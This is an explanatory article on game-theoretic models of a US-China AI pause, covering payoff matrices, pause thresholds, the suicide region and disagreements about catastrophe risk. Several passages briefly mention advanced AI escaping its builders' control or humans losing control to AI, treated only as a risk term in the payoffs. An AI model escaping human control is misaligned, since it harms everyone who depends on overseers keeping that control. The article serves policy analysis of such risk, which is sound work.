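# An AI development pause as a two-country game: payoffs, equilibria and differing beliefs about risk

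## What does it mean to model an AI pause as a game between two countries?

In a coordinated pause on AI, rival developers, or the countries they work in, all stop building more capable AI systems at the same time. People who propose one usually fear a catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over advanced AI that ruins every country, whoever built the system. Whether the United States and China could maintain a pause depends partly on their incentives. Since late 2024, several research groups have analyzed the question with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their simplest models, each of two countries chooses either to pause, which means it stops developing more capable AI, or to race, which means it develops advanced AI as fast as it can.

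### Calls for a pause, and the usual objection

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Other AI research and existing products would continue. The companies did not stop, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In October 2025 the institute made a larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on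 essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Unlike the letter's six-month minimum, these conditions might take decades to meet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, nonetheless described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His comment is reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

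The prominent requests from inside the industry in 2026 were milder. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that it is, but he does not want training to halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A model in which countries can only pause or race leaves out this kind of slower, safer development.

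Amodei's reason is a version of the standard objection that whoever stops hands the lead to the other side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had answered the objection by arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, but supporters of an open-ended prohibition can't use that argument.

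A subtler form of the objection concerns agreements. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a 2024 passage by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected any treaty to be unstable. He thought governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. This differs from the objection to stopping alone, and a payoff matrix helps keep the two separate. People often confuse them. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a bilateral agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally.

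### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix is a table with one row for each of the first player's choices and one column for each of the second's. Each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's, and a higher number means that player prefers the outcome. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example from the early nuclear arms race. Building bombs lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that has bombs while its rival has none can take 2 from the rival.

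| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If neither country builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If A alone builds, it spends 1 and takes 2 from B, so A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B alone builds (the top right cell), the payoffs are swapped. If both build, they deter each other, so neither takes anything and each loses the 1 it spent.

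A country's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other country does. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building (the first numbers in the left column), so it builds. If B builds, A gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building, so it still builds. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is a best response whatever the other country does. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for B. Both countries build and end up in the bottom right cell, which is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would be better off in the top left cell, where both refrain, but from there each would gain by switching to building.

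Whether a strategy is dominant depends on which consequences the modeller includes in the payoffs. In the race between AI companies in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development has a higher payoff than safe development in a single round, whatever the other company does. This is because the round's payoffs leave out the danger of unsafe work, which accumulates separately as a risk of a setback for the company that does it. The single-round table therefore can't show whether unsafe development is the better strategy over the whole race.

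A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together than about the coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend would leave alone. The payoffs don't determine which shop they end up at. Finding a game's equilibria shows which outcomes would last if the players reached them, but predicting the outcome requires more information, such as what each player expects the other to do.

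### Four payoffs and four games

If each country can either pause or race, there are four possible outcomes. A country's payoff is R when both pause, T when it races alone, S when it pauses alone, and M when both race (textbooks often write P instead of M). The ranking of these payoffs is enough to determine which kind of game the country is in.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
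| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > M > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T, M > S and R > M | Both pause, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > R, M > S and M > R | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > M | Both pause |

The bomb-building matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the dominant strategy for both countries even though both would prefer that both pause. The name comes from a thought experiment that originated at RAND, a research institute, in the 1950s. As retold in RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two captured partners in crime can each keep silent or betray the other in the hope of going free.

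In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes for the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. If an AI pause has this structure, mutual pause and mutual race are both equilibria, and both countries prefer the pause. Writers on AI also call this a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* again uses nuclear weapons as the example, this time the decision to fire them. Suppose each side can always strike back, but less strongly if the other has struck first. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets −2 and the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each side therefore does best to hold fire if it expects the other to hold fire (0 rather than −2), and to strike if it expects an attack (−4 rather than −5).

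In deadlock, racing is dominant and both countries prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so they have nothing to negotiate. In harmony, pausing is a best response whatever the other country does, so a country would pause even if its rival kept racing.

Researchers disagree about which game the AI race is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence would itself cause great-power war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the prisoner's dilemma as the game that advocates of racing have in mind, and then dispute that view. They warn readers to put little weight on their payoff numbers beyond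 their order. The order is enough to identify the game, but the sizes begin to matter once a country is unsure what its rival will do and has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

The two objections concern different payoffs. "We cannot stop alone" means that M is greater than S, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. Someone can fully accept this and still favour an agreement. Aschenbrenner worries that T is greater than R, meaning that a country would cheat even if its rival kept its word. If he is right, a bare promise cannot hold. If he is wrong, and both countries also prefer the pause to a mutual race, the difficulty is assuring each country that the other will pause.

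### Where the payoffs come from

The base model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives all four payoffs from a few quantities. W is what a country gets if it wins the race safely, L is what it gets if its rival wins safely, and D is what it gets if there is a catastrophe. A mutual pause counts as 0, so the other values are gains and losses relative to a world in which nobody builds the technology. p is the probability a country assigns to catastrophe if someone builds advanced AI by racing. In the worked examples here, W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90, so a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measured values.

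Setting L at −10 means assuming that the loser loses exactly as much as the winner gains. One could argue for a smaller loss. Roussel and colleagues allow for a loser that still benefits somewhat from the winner's technology, and cures for disease would presumably cross borders.

No country knows beforehand whether a race will end well, so a payoff that involves racing is an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If a country that puts p at 5 percent races alone, it expects a 95 percent chance of a safe win and a 5 percent chance of ruin, so T is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90), or 5. If it pauses while its rival races, the safe result is worth −10 instead of 10, so S is 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−90), or −14. If both race, the base model gives each an even chance of coming first, so the values of winning and losing safely cancel out and M is 0.05 × (−90),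 or −4.5. A country that puts p at 20 percent gets a different column of payoffs from the same calculations.

| Payoff | Country that believes p = 5% | Country that believes p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 |
| T (races alone) | 5 | −10 |
| M (both race) | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (pauses alone) | −14 | −26 |

The payoffs in the left column are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and those in the right column as in a stag hunt. The pause threshold, the lowest p at which a country would rather pause than race when its rival pauses, lies somewhere between the two beliefs. The technology and the stakes are the same in both columns. Two governments could read the same safety reports, arrive at different values of p, and so face different payoff matrices. Each acts on its own estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate. Roussel and colleagues also say that players act on their perception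 of the danger, but in their model both states share one figure for the cost of catastrophe, and they leave differing beliefs for later work.

Two countries with the same beliefs can still be in different games if one is more likely to win the race. Suppose both put p at 5 percent, but one has an 80 percent chance of winning if both race. For the leader, M rises from −4.5 to 1.2, which is better than a mutual pause, so its game is deadlock. For the laggard, M falls to −10.2 and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

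These sums make the questionable assumption that p is a fixed property of racing. Amodei objects to this way of thinking, which he compares to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. Modellers can partly address his objection by adding choices to the game. Roussel and colleagues suggest a third option, in which a state keeps developing AI but with more attention to safety, and they guess that it would be rational only under quite specific conditions.

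### What two players leave out

Companies build AI systems, so some modellers make them the players instead of countries. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Applying the model to countries would mean reconsidering the payoffs. The firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would find restraint easier, and a government has more reason than a shareholder to care about those losses.

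The model also leaves out third countries. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by arguing that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are immensely concentrated. They concede that more states may acquire the capacity and, based on earlier work, expect that extra players would narrow the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. A two-country result that favours a pause therefore probably slightly overstates the case for one in a world with five players. They accept the simplification because each complication makes a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Using two players also suits the dispute, since people who say that a pause would hand over the lead nearly always have one rival in mind.

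Treating a country as a single mind is harder to defend. The United States elects a president every four years, and what helps a party keep office may conflict with the country's long-term interest. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of slowing down, and the president refused within days. A matrix includes only one set of American payoffs. In practice those are the payoffs of whoever can order a pause at the time, and the next administration may hold a different p.

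## How do the stakes and the chance of catastrophe decide whether a pause can hold?

With the stakes in the examples above, a country would break a pause that its rival was keeping if it put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, but not if it put the chance at 20 percent. The base model shows the point between these two estimates at which the temptation to cheat disappears, and what moves that point. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, published the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* in August 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with many writers on AI risk.

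In this model each country chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen. Whichever country builds advanced AI first settles the outcome for both, and a system that arrives later can't cause a catastrophe or prevent one. Written as formulas, the four payoffs from the earlier examples are:

- R = 0 (both pause)
- T = (1 − p)W + pD (the country races alone)
- S = (1 − p)L + pD (the country pauses alone)
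- M = ½(1 − p)(W + L) + pD (both race)

T, S and M all end in pD, because a catastrophe costs a country the same whoever causes it.

### The pause threshold

Suppose the rival pauses. A country can pause too and get 0, or race and get T, so it does better to pause when T is below 0. D is a negative number, and the condition is easier to read with |D|, the size of the loss:

(1 − p)W < p|D|

The left side is the expected gain from a safe win and the right side is the expected loss from a catastrophe. Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + |D|), so the country prefers to pause once p is above

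p* = W / (W + |D|)

If W is 10 and |D| is 90, the pause threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. At that chance of catastrophe, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so the country is indifferent between racing and pausing.

The threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a win is, so multiplying both stakes by a thousand would not change it.

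| Size of the catastrophe, \|D\| | Pause threshold, p* |
|---|---|
| Equal to W | 50% |
| 9 times W | 10% |
| 99 times W | 1% |

Papenhausen considers nine times a conservative figure and 99 times plausible, since a catastrophe would mean that humans permanently lose control of their future and probably die out. One reader of the essay was less sure, because W might be as large as |D| or larger for somebody who cares about everything a controlled superintelligence could achieve over the long run. The reader also suggested that a leader might have a more selfish reason to value winning, the hope that advanced AI will cure ageing in time. Papenhausen replied that people in government don't consider life extension in these decisions. The reader expected them to start doing so at about the time they start to take extinction seriously.

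People tend to leave out W when they argue about risk. If a leader's W rose from 10 to 30 while D stayed at −90, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. Two governments could agree on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and still differ over a pause because one expected more from victory.

### The same stakes on either side of the threshold

The payoffs worked out earlier for the two beliefs fill the next two matrices. In the first, both countries put p at 5 percent, which is below the threshold:

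| p = 5% | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Country races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for both countries, as in any prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with −4.5.

When both countries put p at 20 percent, the payoffs are lower in every cell but the top left:

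| p = 20% | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Country races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

The game is now a stag hunt, in which mutual pause and mutual race are both equilibria. Racing against a country that pauses now brings −10 instead of 5, so neither country gains by leaving a mutual pause (the top left cell). Mutual race is still an equilibrium because a country that stopped alone would go from −18 to −26.

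If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. At 20 percent, Papenhausen argues that a treaty strictly needs no enforcement, only a way for each country to be sure the other is complying. This argument considers only the incentives in the matrix and leaves out domestic politics and the personal relations between leaders, either of which could wreck an agreement that both countries had reason to keep.

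Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself start a pause. Two countries that are already racing are in the bottom right cell, where each does better to continue until it has good reason to think that the other will stop at the same time. Both countries also have to be above the threshold. A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent can't keep a pause going with a rival that puts it at 5 percent.

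### How much it matters that losing is bad

L does not appear in the formula for p*, even though fear of losing is the most common reason people give for racing. L is what a country gets when its rival wins, and a rival that pauses can't win. For the same reason, the formula leaves out the chance of coming first if both countries race.

L does affect how a country compares a mutual race with a mutual pause. Suppose that losing is harmless, so that L is 0, perhaps because the winner shares its medicines and otherwise leaves the loser alone. If there is no catastrophe, a mutual race then gives each country an even chance of 10 or 0, an average of 5. At a p of 5 percent, the race is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 90, or 0.25, which is slightly better than a mutual pause. Both countries would rather race than pause together, so the game is a deadlock. A mutual race and a mutual pause are equally good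 when 5(1 − p) equals 90p, at a p of about 5.3 percent. From there up to 10 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent a stag hunt, as before.

Now suppose instead that defeat is disastrous and L is −50. At a p of 20 percent, a country that pauses alone gets −58 and a country in a mutual race gets −34. Racing alone still brings −10, so the game remains a stag hunt. But a country that pauses while its rival races now does 24 worse than if it had raced too, compared with 8 worse when L was −10. A country that dreads defeat can still keep a pause, but it will want much better evidence that its rival is keeping it.

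### Why the danger does not deter a country whose rival is racing

If the rival races, the country compares M with S. Subtracting one from the other gives

M − S = ½(1 − p)(W − L)

The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels. With W at 10 and L at −10, racing against a rival that races is better than pausing by 9.5 when p is 5 percent and by 8 when p is 20 percent. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the gap. If D were −900, a country that put p at 20 percent would get −180 by racing and −188 by pausing, which is still a difference of 8. If its rival paused, the same country would get −172 by racing, so it would have a very strong reason to keep a mutual pause but no reason to pause alone.

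If the rival races, the country faces the same danger whether or not it stops, so its own choice affects only who wins if there is no catastrophe. An online forum comment headed *Claim* derives the same threshold as Papenhausen from a similar game, and adds that mutual racing is an equilibrium however small the difference between winning and losing. In the formula, M is greater than S whenever W is greater than L and catastrophe is not certain.

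The cancellation depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added to the risk, a country could make itself safer by pausing, and for some values of p it would do so even if its rival raced.

### The suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan has built a theory of the AI race on this cancellation. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from real options theory, which treats an investment as a right that its holder can use now or later. In this theory, waiting is usually better when the results are very uncertain, since the holder may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake. Few investments are as uncertain as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that humans can. Tan wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up anyway, while acknowledging that the result could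 be a global catastrophe.

In Tan's model two countries compete to be the first to deploy AGI. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the investment, and π is the probability that the system is safe, which increases with the time spent on safety research. If the winner takes everything, the two countries can expect:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)|D| − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)|D|

The follower bears the same expected loss from a catastrophe as the leader, so the loss cancels when a country compares the two positions. Leading is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls the value of V at which this begins the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on |D|. The survival threshold is the value of V above which deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff, counting the possible catastrophe, and it rises with |D|. Between the two thresholds is the suicide region, where a country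 hurries to deploy a system from which it expects a loss.

For example, let V be 10, |D| be 90, π be 80 percent and I be 1. The leader's expected payoff is 8 − 18 − 1 = −11, and the follower's is −18. The prize of 10 is in the suicide region, between the preemption threshold of 1.25 and the survival threshold of 23.75. Each country would rather lead and get −11 than follow and get −18, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

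Tan concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they do not change these payoffs. Tan also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts governments to the danger. It might convince them that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out however large it is.

The algebra is correct, and it agrees with the base model about a country whose rival is racing. But Tan's follower is always in a world where somebody has deployed AGI. A country whose rival is pausing can also pause, so that nobody deploys it, and in the example that outcome is worth 0 instead of −18. When the country compares this outcome with leading, the risk of catastrophe appears only on the leading side, so it doesn't cancel out. The suicide region and the stag hunt contain the same cases. If I is 0, a country is in the suicide region when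 (1 − π)|D| is greater than πV. Writing p for 1 − π and W for V gives p|D| > (1 − p)W, which is the condition for p to be above p*. A country in Tan's suicide region would race if its rival raced, but it would keep a pause if its rival did.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. Tan argues that in a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire survives, so the harm from a war does raise the threshold for striking first. That threshold has the same formula as the survival threshold. Tan considers AI different because waiting gives no protection against a rival's failed system. That is true if the rival is going to deploy one, but if the rival has stopped, waiting is as safe as in the nuclear case.

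Tan accepts part of this when discussing monitoring. If reliable inspections showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leading country could ignore the threat and concentrate on safety. Tan expects this restraint to end when one country gets close to AGI, because a laggard that could see its rival about to finish might launch an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper is therefore a stronger argument against a pause that begins late, or that nobody can check, than against pauses in general.

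Warning shots also look more useful once a mutual pause is an option. Suppose a disaster raised both countries' estimates of p from 5 to 12 percent. Each would still race if the other did. But the value of racing while the other paused would fall from 5 to −2, so both countries would have reason to keep a pause that neither could have been relied on to keep before.

The loss from a catastrophe does not always cancel out, even when a country's rival is racing. Many developers believe they are more careful than their competitors. If a country gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, its loss from following is 27 instead of 18, and its gain from leading rises from 7 to 16. Tan calls the extra 9 the "saviour premium". It grows with |D|, so the countries that fear a catastrophe most can have the most reason to hurry. This too assumes that the rival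 will go ahead, since a rival that has paused will not release an unsafe system.

### A choice between fast and slower development

RAND's one-shot game splits in a similar way, although the countries' choices differ from those in the base model. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The baseline pace is slower and safer, so it is closer to what Amodei has asked for than to a pause.

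The country that reaches the technology first receives A and the other receives B. Both amounts are positive, since the second country also benefits from adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, each country loses c because of the added danger. When only one accelerates, the country at baseline still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first.

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it loses c by accelerating. If the gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

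For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Outcome for a country | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| Stays at baseline alone | 34 | 24 |

When c is 10, a country facing a baseline rival raises its payoff from 60 to 66 by accelerating, so an agreement to go slowly would be hard to keep. When c is 20, accelerating would lower its payoff from 60 to 56. If the rival accelerates, the country gains 16 by also accelerating at either value of c, because it loses c whether or not it accelerates.

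In this game, unlike in the base model, the loser's payoff affects whether cooperation can last. If B were 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, and even a c of 10 would make the game a stag hunt. This is because cooperation at RAND's baseline pace still produces a winner and a loser. Each country knows that it may come second even if both keep their word, and the worse second place is, the more it wants to improve its odds. A pause removes that worry while it lasts.

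Cheating may achieve less under an agreement to slow development than under a pause, which is an advantage of slowing down. In the base model, a country that breaks a pause is certain to come first. In the RAND example, a country that breaks the agreement only raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. With x at 0.05, its chance would rise to 95 percent, the gain would be 36, and neither value of c in the table would deter it. An agreement on pace is therefore easier to keep when speeding up gives a country only a small lead.

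The report by Abraham and colleagues does not favour the prisoner's dilemma over the coordination game, despite its title. They treat c as a single cost, without separating how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be, and do not estimate its value. They also assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits in the same way. Their many-round version adds the returns countries earn from AI along the way, which can make cooperation easier or harder.

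### Why writers disagree about which game it is

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven of the paper by Roussel and colleagues, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold. Most of the writers on both sides can agree with the formula for p* but differ over which values to put into it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties is mainly about W. If governments recognize the danger and the prize at the same time, as he expects, p and W rise together. Suppose a government's p rose from 5 to 20 percent and its W from 10 to 90. The threshold would be 50 percent, racing alone would be worth 54, and the treaty would be as unstable as Aschenbrenner predicts. But a government that came to see the technology as that powerful would presumably also see losing control of it as worse. If |D| rose ninefold along with W, the threshold would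 stay at 10 percent, and a government with a p of 20 percent would keep the treaty. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore holds only if governments raise their estimate of the prize more than their estimate of the danger.

Papenhausen quotes and answers a 2026 post by a second opponent, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If one country secretly built a safe system, a rival that had kept the pause would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless a country's p was "well north of 50%".

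If the rival pauses, the model gives a threshold p* of 50 percent only when a catastrophe is no worse than a win is good. A threshold of 75 percent would require a win to be three times as good as a catastrophe is bad. Few people who take the possibility of extinction seriously would accept that, and Papenhausen does not. The fear of a secret project is more reasonable, but it affects S, the payoff from pausing alone, and not p*. S would matter a great deal to a country that expected its rival to cheat. Ash's high figure is easier to defend for a treaty that nobody can verify than for treaties in general.

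Papenhausen also reinterprets Ash's nuclear comparison. If building AI is equivalent to firing a weapon, then the right analogy is the stag hunt over whether to strike, not the decision to build an arsenal. An even closer case is the worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated that the probability was small. If it had been high enough, neither side in the war would have wanted to run the test, whatever the advantage of having the bomb.

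Katja Grace, a researcher who has long questioned the language of an arms race, made the same point earlier with simpler numbers. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race. Building costs 1, and a country that builds while its rival does not takes 10 from it. In what Grace calls the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, and both countries lose the 10 they have. Grace then mixes the two, with a 50 percent chance of doom whenever anyone builds:

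| Grace's mixed game | Other refrains | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. In Grace's example, a catastrophe is only as bad as a win is good, so the game becomes a stag hunt only when the chance of doom reaches 45 percent. That is slightly below the 50 percent in the base model because building has a cost. The example shows that anyone who calls the race an arms race has assumed a low chance of doom or mild consequences, and should state that assumption. Grace notes that the numbers are invented and that extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research, so the example can't show that the real race is a stag hunt.

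In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the stag hunt without estimating p. They share two premises with advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its builder's existence if it escaped control. They add the risks of war and of damage to democracy, and conclude that a state would prefer not to build as long as these dangers were more than negligible. In their illustrative matrix, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. The printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.

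In the base model, a more than negligible danger is not enough for a pause to hold, since a country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would still race. The paper reaches a different result because it assumes that states seek only security, not dominance. Such states gain little from winning compared with a world in which nobody builds, so W is small. With W at 1 and |D| at 90, the threshold is about 1.1 percent. Readers who think that great powers also want dominance for its own sake should expect a higher threshold and find the paper less convincing.

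Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as just as bad for a state as human extinction, so L equals D. This leaves the threshold unchanged but makes pausing alone the worst possible outcome. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A state that cares only about survival would build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk of ruin. Verification would change that decision if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10 percent, even if nobody's opinion of the technology changed.

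*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose the race, that it could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or that humans could lose control to AI. The last two could ruin both countries. If war were as bad as a loss of control, a modeller could add to p the probability of a war that a mutual pause would prevent. A government that gave each of these two dangers a 5 percent chance would then be at the threshold.

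Two further models share the names of the games in this dispute but mostly address other questions. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call global AI competition a stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and because countries gain more by working together. The stag, or reward for cooperating, includes avoiding dangerous misunderstandings and developing commercial AI to mutual advantage. A country could agree with this and still reject a pause, because a pause would delay some of those commercial gains. On the other side, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Whether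 two countries would sabotage each other is a separate question from whether either would break a pause.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the stag hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the fact that companies and governments are obviously racing doesn't show which game they are in. To find out, one would have to know what each country would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. To this extent, the base model supports Grace's argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She admits that denying there is a race can sound absurd, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even from a selfish point of view.

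## What happens when the two countries disagree about the risk?

Published models of the AI race, including the one by Abraham and colleagues, usually assume that both sides have the same view of the danger. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, both firms face one common risk of disaster and know how it grows. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent for both states. Real governments may disagree widely. Including their disagreement in the base model takes only one change. Each country has its own p, and knows the other's without adopting it.

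### A worried country and a less worried one

Suppose that country A puts p at 20 percent and country B puts it at 5 percent, with the same stakes as before. A's payoffs come first in each cell:

| | B pauses (B's p = 5%) | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses (A's p = 20%)** | 0, 0 | −26, 5 |
| **A races** | −10, −14 | −18, −4.5 |

Each country calculates its payoff from its own belief about the risk, so the two payoffs in a cell can differ widely. In the bottom right cell, both countries are in the same race, but A expects a payoff of −18 and B expects −4.5.

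B's payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so racing is its dominant strategy. A's payoffs are those of a stag hunt, so it prefers to match B's choice. Since A knows B's estimate of the risk, it can work out that B will race. In the right column, where B races, A gets −18 by racing and −26 by pausing, so it races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although A would have kept a pause with a country that shared its estimate.

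A can reach this conclusion only if it knows what B believes, but B doesn't need to know anything about A. To A, B looks like the rival in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), who may be a "crazy type" that never stops. But B is rational and has a low p.

Both countries would be better off pausing together, even by B's estimate (0 instead of −4.5). B could therefore sincerely believe that a treaty was in its interest, sign it, and then break it. A can foresee this, so A has no reason to keep the treaty either, unless penalties or payments change B's incentives.

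In the base model, a pause can hold only if each country's p is above its own threshold. When both countries have the same stakes, the less worried country's estimate must therefore be above 10 percent.

Averaging the two estimates is misleading. Estimates of 20 and 5 percent average 12.5 percent, which is above the threshold, yet no pause can hold. Two countries that both put p at 11 percent have a lower average but could keep a pause. Supporters of a pause should try to persuade B, since raising its estimate from 5 to 11 percent would be enough, while raising A's from 20 to 40 percent would not make a pause possible. Even if A became 99 percent sure that a race would end in catastrophe, it would still race, because it would get −89.1 by racing against B and −89.2 by pausing while B raced. This result depends on the base model's assumption that a second racer adds no danger.

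The same thing happens in the RAND game. In the earlier example, a country gained 16 by accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace, before counting the added danger, c. Suppose one country puts c at 10 and the other at 20. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second then gets 40 by accelerating and 24 by staying at baseline, so it accelerates too.

A pause therefore requires both sides to be worried enough about the risk. Papenhausen, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called it "not zero". He concludes that, given these executives' estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. But their estimates don't show whether China's leaders think the risk is above their own threshold. Papenhausen mentions a speech in which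 Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, but admits that an outsider can't easily tell what to make of it.

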